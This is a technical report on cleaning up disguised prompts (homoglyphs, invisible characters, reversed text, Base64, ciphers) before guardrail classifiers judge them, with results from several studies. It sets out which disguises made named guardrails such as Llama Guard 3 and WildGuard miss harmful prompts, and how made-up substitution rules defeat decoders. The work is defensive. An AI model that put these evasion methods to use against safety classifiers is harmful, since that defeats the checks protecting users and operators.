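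The order of the steps matters too. Mady and colleagues describe their pipeline as idempotent, meaning that running it again changes nothing. A canonicaliser needs this property, but whether the pipeline has it depends on the look-alike table. If someone writes "gardёn" with the Cyrillic letter "ё" and the table has no entry for it, step 3 removes the two dots and leaves a Cyrillic "е", which only a second run would replace with the Latin letter.

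### Why NFKC leaves Cyrillic letters alone

*Data interference* (2025), a study of emojis and homoglyphs in text collections, lists Unicode's four normalisation forms as background. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. NFC joins the letter and accent into one character, and NFD separates them. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also replace compatibility variants, such as full-width letters, with ordinary characters. Step 3 of the pipeline above uses NFKD because separate accents are easy to delete.

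Unicode normalisation forms such as NFKC replace characters according to a list of equivalents in the Unicode standard, not by comparing their shapes. The Cyrillic "а" has no equivalent on that list because it is a letter of another alphabet, not a variant of the Latin "a". If NFKC replaced it with the Latin letter, it would corrupt Russian text. NFKC also leaves zero-width spaces in place, so a pipeline needs separate steps for homoglyphs and invisible characters.

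In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text based on the language model RoBERTa. It initially caught all the machine-written samples, but 41% passed as human after they replaced 20% of the characters, about 60 per text, with look-alikes (homoglyphs). Applying NFKC left the figure at 41%, while a table of common look-alikes cut it to 2%.

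The difference is large, but it was measured with one detector on English text. That detector was already unreliable, since at its default threshold it labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written. Creanga and Dinu report no false-positive rate for cleaned text, so their test does not show whether the table caused new errors.

### Disguising harmless text as well

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) ran a broader test with nine detectors. Their main collection had 720 machine-written and 1,440 human-written documents from the RAID benchmark. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of undisguised human documents. Then they disguised both the human and the machine-written documents, since ordinary writing can also pick up invisible characters or odd formatting.

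One of the detectors scores how predictable a text is to a language model. On undisguised text, it had a 75% chance of ranking a machine-written document above a human one. Adding zero-width characters to only the machine-written documents raised that chance to nearly 100%. When the human documents contained them too, the chance fell to 58%, and the detector wrongly flagged 98% of the human documents. It had mostly reacted to the invisible characters. A guardrail test that disguises only harmful prompts could overstate the guardrail's accuracy in the same way.

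Shill and Nandi then deleted the zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC. The wrongly flagged share fell back from 98.5% to 1.0%. The next table shows how many machine-written documents the detectors caught after clean-up, as a percentage of what they caught without any disguise.

| Disguise | Clean-up | Range across the nine detectors |
|---|---|---|
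| Zero-width characters | Basic | 100% |
| Homoglyphs | Basic | 86–104% |
| Extra spaces | Basic | 0–92% |
| Extra spaces | Basic, plus shortening runs of spaces | 90–100% |

The clean-up exactly restored 97% of the documents with zero-width characters but only 31% of those with homoglyphs, mainly because the table lacked one Cyrillic look-alike for the capital "I". The detectors still recovered most of their accuracy, so they did not need a perfect copy of the original.

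Clean-up did nothing against synonyms, because they contain only ordinary letters and a character-level program has nothing to correct. Binoculars, one of the stronger detectors, caught 74% of the documents before synonyms replaced about a fifth of the words in each, and 30% afterwards.

### Damage to clean text

A longer look-alike table catches more disguised characters but changes more ordinary text. Shill and Nandi compared their 47 pairs with Unicode's full published list, which has 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters. They also used a second benchmark, DetectRL.

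| Measure | 47 pairs | Full Unicode list |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters restored, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Substituted characters restored, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Undisguised documents altered, RAID | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Undisguised documents altered, DetectRL | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Detectors that wrongly flagged more undisguised human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Shill and Nandi had matched the short table to the homoglyphs in RAID, and on that benchmark the full list restored hardly any more characters. On DetectRL, the short table missed more than a third of the characters. A short table is therefore safer for ordinary text, but only if its makers know which characters to expect.

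The full list does harm partly because Unicode designed it for checking whether two names look alike, which doesn't require the converted names to be readable. The list turns look-alikes of the capital "I" into a lower-case "l", so a disguised "Iris" would become "lris". That is fine for comparing names, but a classifier would then get the misspelled word as its input.

However, the full list may not be why all four detectors wrongly flagged more human text, because the version that used it also seems to have shortened runs of spaces. When Shill and Nandi added that step to the short table, one of the four again wrongly flagged more human text.

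In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) found that narrow clean-up rules left most of the harm from unfamiliar Unicode tricks in place. Broader rules, written with the tests in mind, removed nearly all of it without measurable harm to clean text. Broader rules may therefore be safe if they cover more kinds of character, such as invisible ones, without treating many more letters as look-alikes.

Other steps can also change the meaning of harmless text. NFKC turns "10² seeds" into "102 seeds". Removing accents turns the Polish word "sąd" (court) into "sad" (orchard). Some family emojis are separate figures joined by an invisible character, and deleting it splits them up. A guardrail can clean a copy of the prompt and pass the original to the chat model, in which case these changes matter only if they affect the guardrail's verdict.

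None of these experiments shows whether clean-up would keep a guardrail's false-positive rate low enough. Shill and Nandi measured the rate on 720 undisguised, human-written documents, so each mistake adds 0.14 percentage points. At the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers, 720 documents would produce less than one error on average, so even a doubling of the rate could go unnoticed.

### Whether to clean the training data

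Developers can clean the texts they train a classifier on, the texts it later receives, or both. Mady and colleagues compared these three options with no cleaning on RAID's official test set of 672,000 texts. The figures below are for the version of their detector they recommend, which does not use an extra set of hand-designed features.

| Training texts | Incoming texts | Machine-written texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
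|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5% |
| Cleaned | Not cleaned | 79.5% |
| Not cleaned | Not cleaned | 93.8% |
| Not cleaned | Cleaned | 96.6% |

Cleaning the training texts removed useful examples. RAID includes each text in its original form and in several disguised forms. Undoing a disguise makes the copy identical to the original, so the developers' software discards it as a duplicate. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 remained. A detector trained on the remaining texts had no examples of homoglyphs or zero-width spaces to learn from.

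The effect was greatest on homoglyphs and zero-width spaces. A detector trained on cleaned texts but given uncleaned ones caught 11% of the texts with homoglyphs and 1% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on the raw texts raised these figures to 86% and 74%. Cleaning the incoming texts as well raised both to 97%, the same as for undisguised text.

The benefit of cleaning incoming texts is well supported, because Mady and colleagues compared the same trained detector with and without cleaning. They found a similar benefit in Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that needs no training. The benefit of training on raw texts is less certain when the incoming texts are clean. It was 2.1 points in the table, but results varied by 10.7 points across three training runs of the same configuration that differed only in their random starting point. Training on raw texts also meant training on more texts,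 which may itself have helped.

Cleaning incoming texts made the detector slightly worse at nine of the twelve kinds of text in the benchmark, by between 0.09 and 0.24 percentage points. It made practically no difference on two other collections that contained no Unicode disguises.

### Classifiers that look for harmful text

These results are better evidence about restoring text than about detecting harmful prompts. A program that turns "wаter" back into "water" produces the same text for any classifier. But AI-text detectors classify text by how it is written, so odd characters interfere directly with what they measure. A guardrail classifies a prompt by the request it contains, and it may recognise a partly disguised request without any repair. Clean-up could therefore help guardrails less. It could also do more damage, because the detectors were tested on English articles, reviews and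 similar documents, whereas chatbot users also send code, formulas and text in many languages.

Górski and colleagues' test of Baszta is closer to a guardrail's task. They disguised 520 harmful Polish prompts in six ways and ran the classifier with and without clean-up. The classifier gives each prompt five verdicts, one for each category of harm. The table shows its macro F1, which is the average F1 score across the five categories, and the share of its verdicts that differed from those on the undisguised prompts.

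| Disguise | Macro F1, no clean-up | Macro F1, clean-up | Verdicts changed, no clean-up | Verdicts changed, clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces inside words | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Polish accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
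| Several disguises combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The undisguised prompts scored 0.496, so clean-up recovered about three quarters of the average loss. As in Sørensen and Larsen's spam tests, combined disguises were harder to undo. Górski and colleagues deliberately did not restore missing accents. The word "sad" could mean an orchard or, with its accent missing, a court, and a program cannot tell which the writer meant. The missing accents also hardly affected the classifier.

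Górski and colleagues call their test a "partly closed loop" because their program reversed disguises they had applied themselves. Three of the six disguises had also appeared in the training of the classifier, Baszta. All 520 prompts were harmful, so the test could not show whether clean-up makes Baszta flag more harmless prompts. This matters because Baszta wrongly flagged between 11% and 86% of the harmless texts in four other Polish tests.

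*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested classifiers that detect prompt injection, meaning instructions that try to override a system's own. The classifiers received 405 hostile prompts disguised with digits, homoglyphs or zero-width characters, without any clean-up. Three classifiers whose training included such disguises caught 97% to 99% of them. This suggests that training can sometimes replace clean-up, at least for familiar disguises. The same three classifiers flagged 31% to 46% of a set of harmless prompts on topics such as security and system instructions.

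On the disguised prompts, two general safety classifiers did much worse. Prompt Guard 2 caught 32% and the smallest Llama Guard 3 caught 48%. They caught similar shares of the hostile prompts in the ordinary test set (37% and 42%), so disguise does not explain their poor results, and clean-up would probably not have helped them much.

Character tables are also less useful in some languages. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) studied toxic posts about a genre of romance games and found that nearly 40% of the toxic passages on Weibo, a Chinese social network, used altered wording. Some writers replaced words with others that sound alike, or with the initials of their romanised spelling. The study proposes, but did not test, converting posts to Pinyin, the standard romanisation of Chinese, and comparing the sounds with those of known insults, alongside a table of look-alike characters.

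### Why reversed text stays reversed

Suppose a program replaces each character x with f(x), which is either one character or nothing. For a text of n characters, the clean-up c gives

c(x₁x₂…xₙ) = f(x₁)f(x₂)…f(xₙ).

If the text arrives reversed, the program makes the same replacements in the reversed order:

c(reverse(x)) = reverse(c(x)).

Character clean-up leaves reversed text backwards. To handle reversal, a canonicaliser c would need to give the same output for a text x and its reverse, so that c(reverse(x)) = c(x). This kind of program does that only if the cleaned text is a palindrome.

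Steps that act on several characters at once do not help with flipped text either. They shorten runs of spaces, join separated letters or remove repeated ones, but they leave the letters and words in the same order. Unicode normalisation can reorder accents on the same letter, but not the letters themselves.

Flipped text in ordinary letters also contains nothing for the program to repair. "Worromot nedrag eht retaw esaelp" and "tomorrow garden the water please" both pass through all five steps unchanged. If a sender has used a right-to-left override, step 4 makes the text worse by deleting it, so a word that displayed as "Bank" becomes "Bnak".

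If reversed text also contains look-alike characters, clean-up can still restore the original letters. It turns "n3dr4g" into "nedrag", which another program can then reverse to get "garden".

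## Can a guardrail turn flipped text back before judging it?

A guardrail can undo a flip exactly, because applying the same flip again restores the original text. Since the sender may have used any flip, or none, the guardrail can try every flip and keep the result that looks most like ordinary language. There appears to be no published test of a guardrail that does this, so the evidence has to come from tests of the separate parts and of similar repairs.

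The possible gain from turning flipped text back is large. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open guardrail classifiers on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. The flipped prompts began with a plain sentence that named the disguise. The table shows how many prompts out of 100 each classifier flagged.

| Form of the prompt | Llama Guard 3, harmful | Llama Guard 3, harmless | WildGuard, harmful | WildGuard, harmless |
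|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98 | 23 | 99 | 45 |
| Word order reversed | 65 | 29 | 73 | 29 |
| All characters reversed | 0 | not reported | 0 | not reported |

These classifiers always give the same verdict on the same text, so perfectly restoring every fully reversed prompt would raise the number of harmful ones they catch from zero to 98 and 99. For prompts with reversed word order, they would catch 33 and 26 more. Perfect restoration would also bring back their usual mistakes on harmless prompts. Those mistakes are unusually frequent here because the harmless prompts deal with the same sensitive topics as the harmful ones.

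### Four readings of one prompt

A decoding view is one candidate reading of an input, which a program produces so that a classifier can check it. For flipped text, the procedure has four steps:

1. Clean up the characters, and join any separately stored accents to their letters so that reversal does not move them onto other letters.
2. Produce four views: the text as received, the text with all its characters reversed, the text with the letters of each word reversed, and the text with its words in reverse order.
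3. Score each view for how natural it looks.
4. Classify the view with the best score. Alternatively, classify all four and treat the prompt as unsafe if any view is unsafe.

Suppose the guardrail receives "worromot nedrag eht retaw esaelp". The table shows the four views with two simple scores. The last column uses the token counts from the earlier example, where the readable forms of this sentence took 5 tokens and the letter-reversed forms took 12.

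| View | Result | Words in the dictionary | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| As received | worromot nedrag eht retaw esaelp | 0 of 5 | 2.7 |
| All characters reversed | please water the garden tomorrow | 5 of 5 | 6.4 |
| Letters reversed within each word | tomorrow garden the water please | 5 of 5 | 6.4 |
| Word order reversed | esaelp retaw eht nedrag worromot | 0 of 5 | 2.7 |

Dictionary scores rule out two of the four views but leave the other two tied. The tie occurs whichever of the four forms arrives, because each form produces the same four views. If the sender reversed only the word order, the text scores 5 of 5 as received, so a guardrail that relied on the dictionary would leave it unchanged.

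Calculating characters per token takes little extra computation, because a guardrail based on a language model has to split the text into tokens anyway. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) tested this score on about 20,000 English prompts and reversed copies of them. They set a threshold for each of four models' tokenisers, between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token. The score separated reversed prompts from ordinary ones with an accuracy of 99.1% to 99.7%. They chose the thresholds on the same prompts, so accuracy on new ones could be somewhat lower.

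They used the score to flag disguised prompts, not to restore them, and did not test it on reversed word order. Reversing the words leaves the average number of characters per token almost unchanged, so the score misses this flip, as the dictionary does.

### Choosing between two word orders

To recognise reversed word order, the guardrail needs a score that depends on the order of words. A simple score estimates how often each word follows the word before it. The probabilities in this example are invented.

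| Original order | Probability | Reversed order | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "water" after "please" | 1 in 1,000 | "garden" after "tomorrow" | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| "the" after "water" | 1 in 10 | "the" after "garden" | 1 in 100 |
| "garden" after "the" | 1 in 1,000 | "water" after "the" | 1 in 1,000 |
| "tomorrow" after "garden" | 1 in 1,000 | "please" after "water" | 1 in 10,000 |
| All four | 1 in 10 billion | All four | 1 in 1,000 trillion |

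The original order is 100,000 times as probable, although both versions contain the same words. Language models can make the comparison more accurately, because they take account of all the preceding words instead of just one. The usual measure is perplexity, which is higher the more unexpected a text is:

perplexity = (1 ÷ probability of the sequence)^(1 ÷ number of steps)

With four steps, the original order has a perplexity of about 316 and the reversed order about 5,600, so the guardrail would choose the original order.

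Zychlinski and Kainan found that perplexity alone did not clearly separate ordinary prompts from disguised ones. But they compared different prompts, whereas this procedure compares four versions of the same prompt. An unusual topic raises the perplexity of all four, so it should affect the choice among them less.

Choosing the best view also meets the formal definition of canonicalisation. Let V(x) be the set of four views of a text x, and let c(x) be the one with the best score. For any of the three flips t,

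V(t(x)) = V(x),  so  c(t(x)) = c(x).

Since c(x) is one of the four views, applying the procedure to it produces the same set and the same choice, so c(c(x)) = c(x). This holds only if the program breaks ties by a rule that doesn't depend on which version it received, such as alphabetical order. It doesn't guarantee that the chosen view is the readable one, which depends on the score.

An operator might prefer to keep the text as received unless another view scores much better. This protects odd but harmless prompts from being changed, but canonicalisation is no longer strict, because a text and its flip may both stay as they are when their scores are close.

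### Short texts, names, code and other languages

Short prompts provide little evidence for the score. Flipping "Draw a dog" can produce "god a ward", "ward a god" or "dog a draw", and every word in all four versions is in the dictionary. Word order probably favours the original, but there are only two pairs of neighbouring words to compare. A one-word prompt such as "stop" (or "pots") has no context. Zychlinski and Kainan found that characters per token worked for prompts as short as about three tokens, but that score needs the reversed words to be unfamiliar, unlike "ward" and "god".

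A program that repairs each word separately can wrongly reverse names. "Nevaeh", a given name, is "heaven" backwards, so a program whose dictionary lacks names would change it to "heaven". Scoring the whole prompt avoids this mistake. "Write a birthday card for Nevaeh" has five dictionary words out of six as received, but only two ("a" and "heaven") when the letters of each word are reversed.

Code contains many strings that are not words in either direction, so all four views may score badly. Shell scripts even use reversed words, ending an "if" block with "fi" and a "case" block with "esac". A guardrail that changed the text only when another view scored much better would usually leave code unchanged.

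An English dictionary recognises almost nothing in a Polish prompt, flipped or not. The score therefore has to cover every language the chat model can read, and each language has its own ambiguous words. In German, "Gras" (grass) is "Sarg" (coffin) backwards. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a program has to work out where the words are before it can reverse their order.

Characters per token also fails on Chinese and Arabic, because ordinary text in those languages can look as fragmented as disguised English. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore run a second, older tokeniser, GPT-2's, which was built mainly for English and splits a three-character Chinese greeting into six pieces. If the lengths of the pieces add up to more than the length of the text, the program classifies the text as being in another script. This prevents false alarms on ordinary Chinese but does not detect reversed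 Chinese, which they left out of their study.

### When only a passage is flipped

Suppose a user writes "What does this mean: nedrag eht retaw". The dictionary contains four of the seven words as received and three when all the characters are reversed. The guardrail would therefore leave the text unchanged, and the classifier would never receive "water the garden". Zhang and colleagues' flipped prompts also began with a plain sentence. A long plain introduction could outweigh a short flipped passage in any score that covers the whole prompt.

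The remedy is to score small stretches of text separately, as Zychlinski and Kainan did with a five-token window that slides along the prompt. A guardrail could extend this to repair by turning back only the stretches that look more natural reversed, producing "What does this mean: water the garden". This mixed version can serve as a fifth view. Finding a passage in which only the word order is reversed would be harder, because the score would have to depend on word order, and five tokens contain only a few pairs of words.

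*Reflex-Guard* already does this for Base64. It looks for encoded stretches in a prompt, decodes them and puts the label "DECODED" in front of the result. The test it describes for Base64 is a run of four characters from the Base64 alphabet, which includes every English letter. The word "garden" would therefore pass, so a practical version also has to check whether the decoded result is readable. Reversed text needs the same check because it also uses ordinary letters.

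A language model could do the decoding instead of a fixed set of flips. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this approach in earlier work at Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*. One model studied the prompt, predicted whether the answer would need decoding, and wrote instructions for a second model to follow, such as reversing the characters in each word. They told the first model not to request any corrections or additions, which could change the content of the answer. They applied this to the chat model's answers, not to incoming prompts. Running it on every prompt would be much slower than reversing a string.

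Flipped passages are often harmless, as in a word puzzle. Decoding them first lets the classifier judge their content. Lee and Ng also recommended decoding disguised spam before classifying it.

### The cost of checking every view

Classifying every view, instead of only the best one, means that a bad score cannot hide the readable version from the classifier. But each extra view is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts in each of five views, the combined rate can be as high as

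5 × 1% = 5%.

That happens if the mistakes never fall on the same prompt. If they are independent, the rate is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%,

and if they always fall on the same prompts, it stays at 1%.

At the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers, five views could produce up to 2,500 false positives per million harmless prompts instead of 500. The operator could keep the total at 500 by setting a stricter threshold that limits each view to 0.01%, but the classifier would then catch fewer harmful prompts.

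The five views are unlikely to cause equal numbers of mistakes. Reversing the letters of a harmless plain-English prompt produces text that means little to the classifier. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard flagged none of the harmful prompts whose characters were all reversed, so they would presumably flag few harmless ones. Other classifiers might flag more, as Llama Guard 4 did with disguised harmless requests in Oblakov and colleagues' test.

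Reversing the word order adds more risk of flagging harmless prompts, because the classifier can still react to the individual words. In Zhang and colleagues' test, each classifier flagged 29 of the 100 harmless prompts in that form. If the classifiers had checked both the plain and reversed versions, Llama Guard 3 would have flagged 29 to 52 of the prompts, and WildGuard 45 to 74. These ranges are rough because the reversed prompts also had the extra opening sentence. The rates on everyday prompts would be much lower.

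Five views also require up to five classifier calls. If the calls ran one after another, the typical delay would rise from 14 milliseconds to about 72 for the fastest guard that Oblakov and colleagues compared, and from 243 milliseconds to 1.2 seconds for the slowest. Running the calls at the same time would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

A compromise is to classify the text as received and also classify the best-scoring view if it differs from that text. Most ordinary prompts would then need one call and flipped prompts two, and the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts would hardly change. But the protection would again depend on the score, because a flipped prompt that the program failed to detect would get no second check.

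### What DecipherGuard's tests found

The closest thing to a test of this approach is the guardrail that Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe in *DecipherGuard*. They developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer-service chatbot was receiving more and more malicious prompts. It extends Llama Guard 3 with a program that decodes prompts before classification and with extra training on examples of jailbreaks.

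The program first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, it identifies the prompt's language. Some jailbreaks use less common languages because guards are trained on little text in them, so if the language is Zulu, the program translates the prompt into English with Google's translation service. If the language isn't Zulu, it checks for a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that a shift of three turns "water" into "zdwhu". The program tries every shift and uses a language detector to find the English version.

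The Caesar step produces 26 decoding views, one of which is the text as received. Yang and colleagues write that the program picks the view most like English, but their pseudocode stops at the first view that the detector labels English. The second method is faster but could stop too early if the detector mislabels a short string. Neither method could be used unchanged for all the flips, because a language detector would presumably also label a sentence with its words reversed, such as "tomorrow garden the water please", as English.

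Yang and colleagues took 1,879 harmful prompts from four public collections and altered each in ten ways, making 18,790 jailbreak prompts. Three of the ten methods were the disguises above. The other seven reframed the request or embedded it in program code, so there was nothing to decode. They also used 2,000 harmless prompts. They used 5% of the jailbreak prompts for the extra training and 80% for testing. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts each system caught.

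| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |
| All ten methods | 57.48% | 94.05% |

These results combine the effects of decoding and training. Llama Guard 3 caught only 81.64% of the unaltered harmful prompts. Base64 decoding restores the original text exactly, so decoding alone could not have raised the detection rate much above that figure. Most of the remaining 17 points must have come from the extra training.

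Yang and colleagues also tested each part separately. Their introduction and results section give different figures for the two versions with extra training, so the table shows both sets. They did not report the false-positive rates, but these can be calculated from another score in the paper.

| Version | Caught, according to the introduction | Caught, according to the results section | False-positive rate |
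|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 57.65% | 57.65% | 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.23% | 76.23% | 0.1% |
| With extra training | 91.67% | 92.31% | 0.9% |
| With both | 92.09% | 94.05% | 1.1% |

The other score is the square root of the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless prompts that pass. For the full system it was 96.44%, so the false-positive rate was

1 − 0.9644² ÷ 0.9405 = 1.1%.

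If the detection rate were 92.09%, as given in the introduction, the score could not have exceeded 96.0% even with no false positives. The rate of 94.05% in the results section is therefore more likely to be correct.

Decoding alone raised the average detection rate across all ten methods by 18.58 percentage points. If it had no effect on the seven methods that left nothing to decode, the average rate for the other three must have risen by about 62 points, from 13% to 75%. The classifier's detection rate on unaltered prompts was 82%, so decoding would have recovered most of the detection lost to those three methods. False positives did not measurably rise, staying at two or three of the 2,000 harmless prompts.

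Extra training looks much better than decoding in this comparison, and adding decoding to the training gained only 0.4 or 1.7 points, depending on which figures are right. But the training examples were all harmful and were disguised with the same ten methods as the test, so a classifier could do well by learning that anything in Base64 is unsafe. The test could not detect this shortcut because its harmless prompts came from a standard set of ordinary instructions and had not been disguised. Decoding avoids this problem because a harmless message in Base64 is still harmless after decoding.

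The decoding program added 37.7 milliseconds to a typical delay of 333 milliseconds. It spent nearly all of that time on the Caesar cipher, at about 1.4 milliseconds for each of the 26 candidates. Scoring four flipped views in the same way would take about 6 milliseconds, although a score that also recognised word order would probably take longer. The measured delay is a poor guide to how long translation takes, because it is a median and few of the prompts were in Zulu.

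Yang and colleagues found that a classifier can regain most of its accuracy when a program recovers the original text. They did not test flipped text, and none of DecipherGuard's three decoders reverses letters or words, but reversal recovers the text as exactly as Base64 decoding does. It is unclear how often a program would choose the right version of the text, especially when only the word order has changed.

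### Rule engines that check several versions

Some guardrails use written rules instead of a language model, which makes it practical to check several versions of every input. The rule engine in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* checks four versions against 93 text patterns: the original, a normalised one, one with repeated characters shortened, and one in lower case. A match in any version contributes to the verdict. This follows the "check all views" rule, but none of the four versions reverses the text.

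The engine took a median of 0.63 milliseconds per input. On a collection of 5,000 texts, it caught 61.05% of the 3,479 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 6.05% of the 1,521 harmless ones. Even that recall overstates how well the engine detects attacks, because about two thirds of the collection were texts inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the four malicious wrappers contained signs of an attack themselves. A rule based only on the wrapper would have caught 72.84% of the malicious texts with no false positives. When the researchers removed duplicates and wrapped texts, the engine's recall fell to 43.48%, while its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%.

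One of the malicious wrappers contained an attack word in an encoding the engine can decode, but the engine flagged only 449 of the 826 texts in that wrapper. Recovering a word helps only if the rules or the classifier then treat it as suspicious. The researchers did not run the engine with fewer versions, so their results don't show how much detection the three extra versions added or how many of the false positives they caused.

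Other rule-based filters commonly decode text before matching it. The filter in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) decodes Base64 and URL-encoded passages. Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025) list Base64 and hexadecimal decoding among standard defences in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, offers a filter that checks normalised copies of each message alongside the original. The filter decodes Base64 and hexadecimal, and rejoins words whose letters have spaces between them. The chat model still receives the original text unless the operator chooses to block or redact matches. Operators can also start by only recording matches, to measure how often the filter is wrong on their own traffic before it blocks anything.

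OpenRouter's filter also looks for scrambled keywords, but only if the first and last letters are in place. If "garden" were on its list, the filter would catch "gadren" but not "nedrag". Reversal is not among the disguises OpenRouter lists. Adding reversed copies would take very little computation, but each copy would be another chance for a pattern to match harmless text.

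## Does decoding hold up against disguises it was not built for?

A decoder that works from a fixed list can undo only the disguises on that list. The four views described above cover three flips, and Yang and colleagues' program covers Base64, Zulu and the Caesar cipher. Spam filters had the same weakness, but public standards determined much of what an email's recipient would see, and no such standard exists for prompts.

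### Who decides what a prompt says

A filter that follows the same published rules as a mail program gets the text the recipient sees, even if the spammer's trick is new. It only has to guess at words that still look odd on the screen, such as "m0ney".

Scanners for malicious software have a similar advantage. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that prepares JavaScript for LLMs that look for malware. Malware authors often encode parts of their code, but the code must include the means of decoding them, or it would not run. Where necessary, CASHEWS runs the decoding steps in an isolated environment and inserts the results into the text the LLM receives. The rules of JavaScript determine those results.

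The author of a prompt can make up a rule and explain it in plain English:

> In this message, "apple" means "water" and "pear" means "garden". Please apple the pear tomorrow.

A capable chat model can work out that this means "please water the garden tomorrow". No list of decoders could include the disguise, because its author has only just invented it. A dictionary score would not detect it either, since every word is ordinary English.

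The canonical form of a prompt therefore depends on which instructions the chat model can follow. A prompt that relies on a rule is a request to a model that can apply the rule, but nonsense to one that can't. An operator who switches to a more capable chat model may expose the same guardrail to more disguises.

Rejecting every prompt that contains a rule would block a lot of normal work. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, pairs its examples of risky prompts with harmless ones of the same form. The harmless ones include a request to replace every "old_name" in a document with "new_name" and a request to decode "Hello World" from Base64.

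An operator could send the chat model the cleaned-up prompt instead of the original, so that both models get the same text. The chat model would then never receive the homoglyphs or reversed words that the guardrail had repaired. But this wouldn't help with the "apple" and "pear" prompt, which contains nothing to clean up. Any damage to harmless text, such as "10²" becoming "102", would also affect the chat model's answer.

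### How the number of views grows

A sender can also combine known disguises. Suppose a guardrail can undo ten transformations, and the sender may have applied up to three of them, one on top of another. The guardrail would have to consider

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 views.

The 1 counts the text as received, and the other numbers count the sequences of one, two and three transformations. With n transformations and a maximum depth of d, the total is 1 + n + n² + … + nᵈ.

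| Transformations | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 21 | 85 | 341 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 11,111 |
| 20 | 21 | 421 | 8,421 | 168,421 |

Classifying 1,111 views one after another would take about 16 seconds, even with the fastest guard that Oblakov and colleagues compared. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless prompts in each view, and the mistakes were independent across views, it would flag about 43% of harmless prompts in at least one view. The real figure would probably be much lower, because most of the views would be gibberish.

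*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), a paper about AI shopping agents, proves that if a scanner combines several checks and uses the most severe result, adding a check can never turn a blocked text into an allowed one. The same is true of views, so adding more cannot lose a detection, but it also cannot remove a false positive.

The totals in the table are upper limits, since different sequences often produce the same text. The three flips can be combined into 40 sequences of up to three steps, but these produce only four different strings. Any series of Caesar shifts produces one of 26 strings. A program can discard the duplicates before it scores anything. Removing duplicates doesn't help with pairs such as Base64 and reversal, which give different results depending on which comes first.

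The program could also drop unpromising views early, as Lee and Ng's decoder did, but it might then discard half-decoded text, which can look as bad as undecoded text. For example, reversing "water" gives "retaw", and moving each letter one place along the alphabet then gives "sfubx". Undoing the shift gives "retaw", which isn't in the dictionary either, so a dictionary score would provide no reason to keep it. In a longer text, a score based on letter frequencies could identify the correct shift, because reversal doesn't change how often each letter occurs. But it couldn't distinguish the reversed text from the original.

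Some disguises have too many versions to try them all. Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) point out in *RASHID*, a study of how language models learn unfamiliar languages, that the number of ways to swap the letters of an alphabet is roughly the factorial of its size. For 26 letters, that is about 4 × 10²⁶. Codebreaking methods can find the right version without trying them all, but they need a considerable amount of text, and many prompts are short.

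### Decoding until nothing changes

A program can avoid much of this search by decoding whatever it recognises, checking the result for further encodings, and stopping when a round changes nothing. For a word encoded twice in Base64, the steps are:

ZDJGMFpYST0= → d2F0ZXI= → water

The third round finds nothing to decode, so the program stops.

This works because Base64 text has a recognisable form. It uses only 64 characters, plus "=" as padding at the end, and its length is normally a multiple of four. The word "stop" also fits this description, but decoding it produces three bytes that are not valid text, so the program can leave it unchanged. Each successful round of decoding shortens the text by about a quarter, so the process has to end.

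CASHEWS uses a loop like this. In one example, the first round joins the pieces of a string into Base64 that the decoder can recognise, and the second round decodes it. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also limit the time, memory and output of each step, because an attacker could otherwise write input that keeps the program running indefinitely. The complete program, which does much more than decode, took a median of 30 seconds on large files. That is too slow for a chatbot, though most prompts are far shorter than those files.

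Louck and colleagues recommend the same approach for text with several layers of encoding, scanning again after each layer, but they did not build or test it.

Reversal has no mark of its own, and a program that kept reversing "nedrag" would produce

nedrag → garden → nedrag → garden → …

and never reach a point where nothing changed. If it stopped after a set number of rounds, the answer would depend on whether that number was odd or even.

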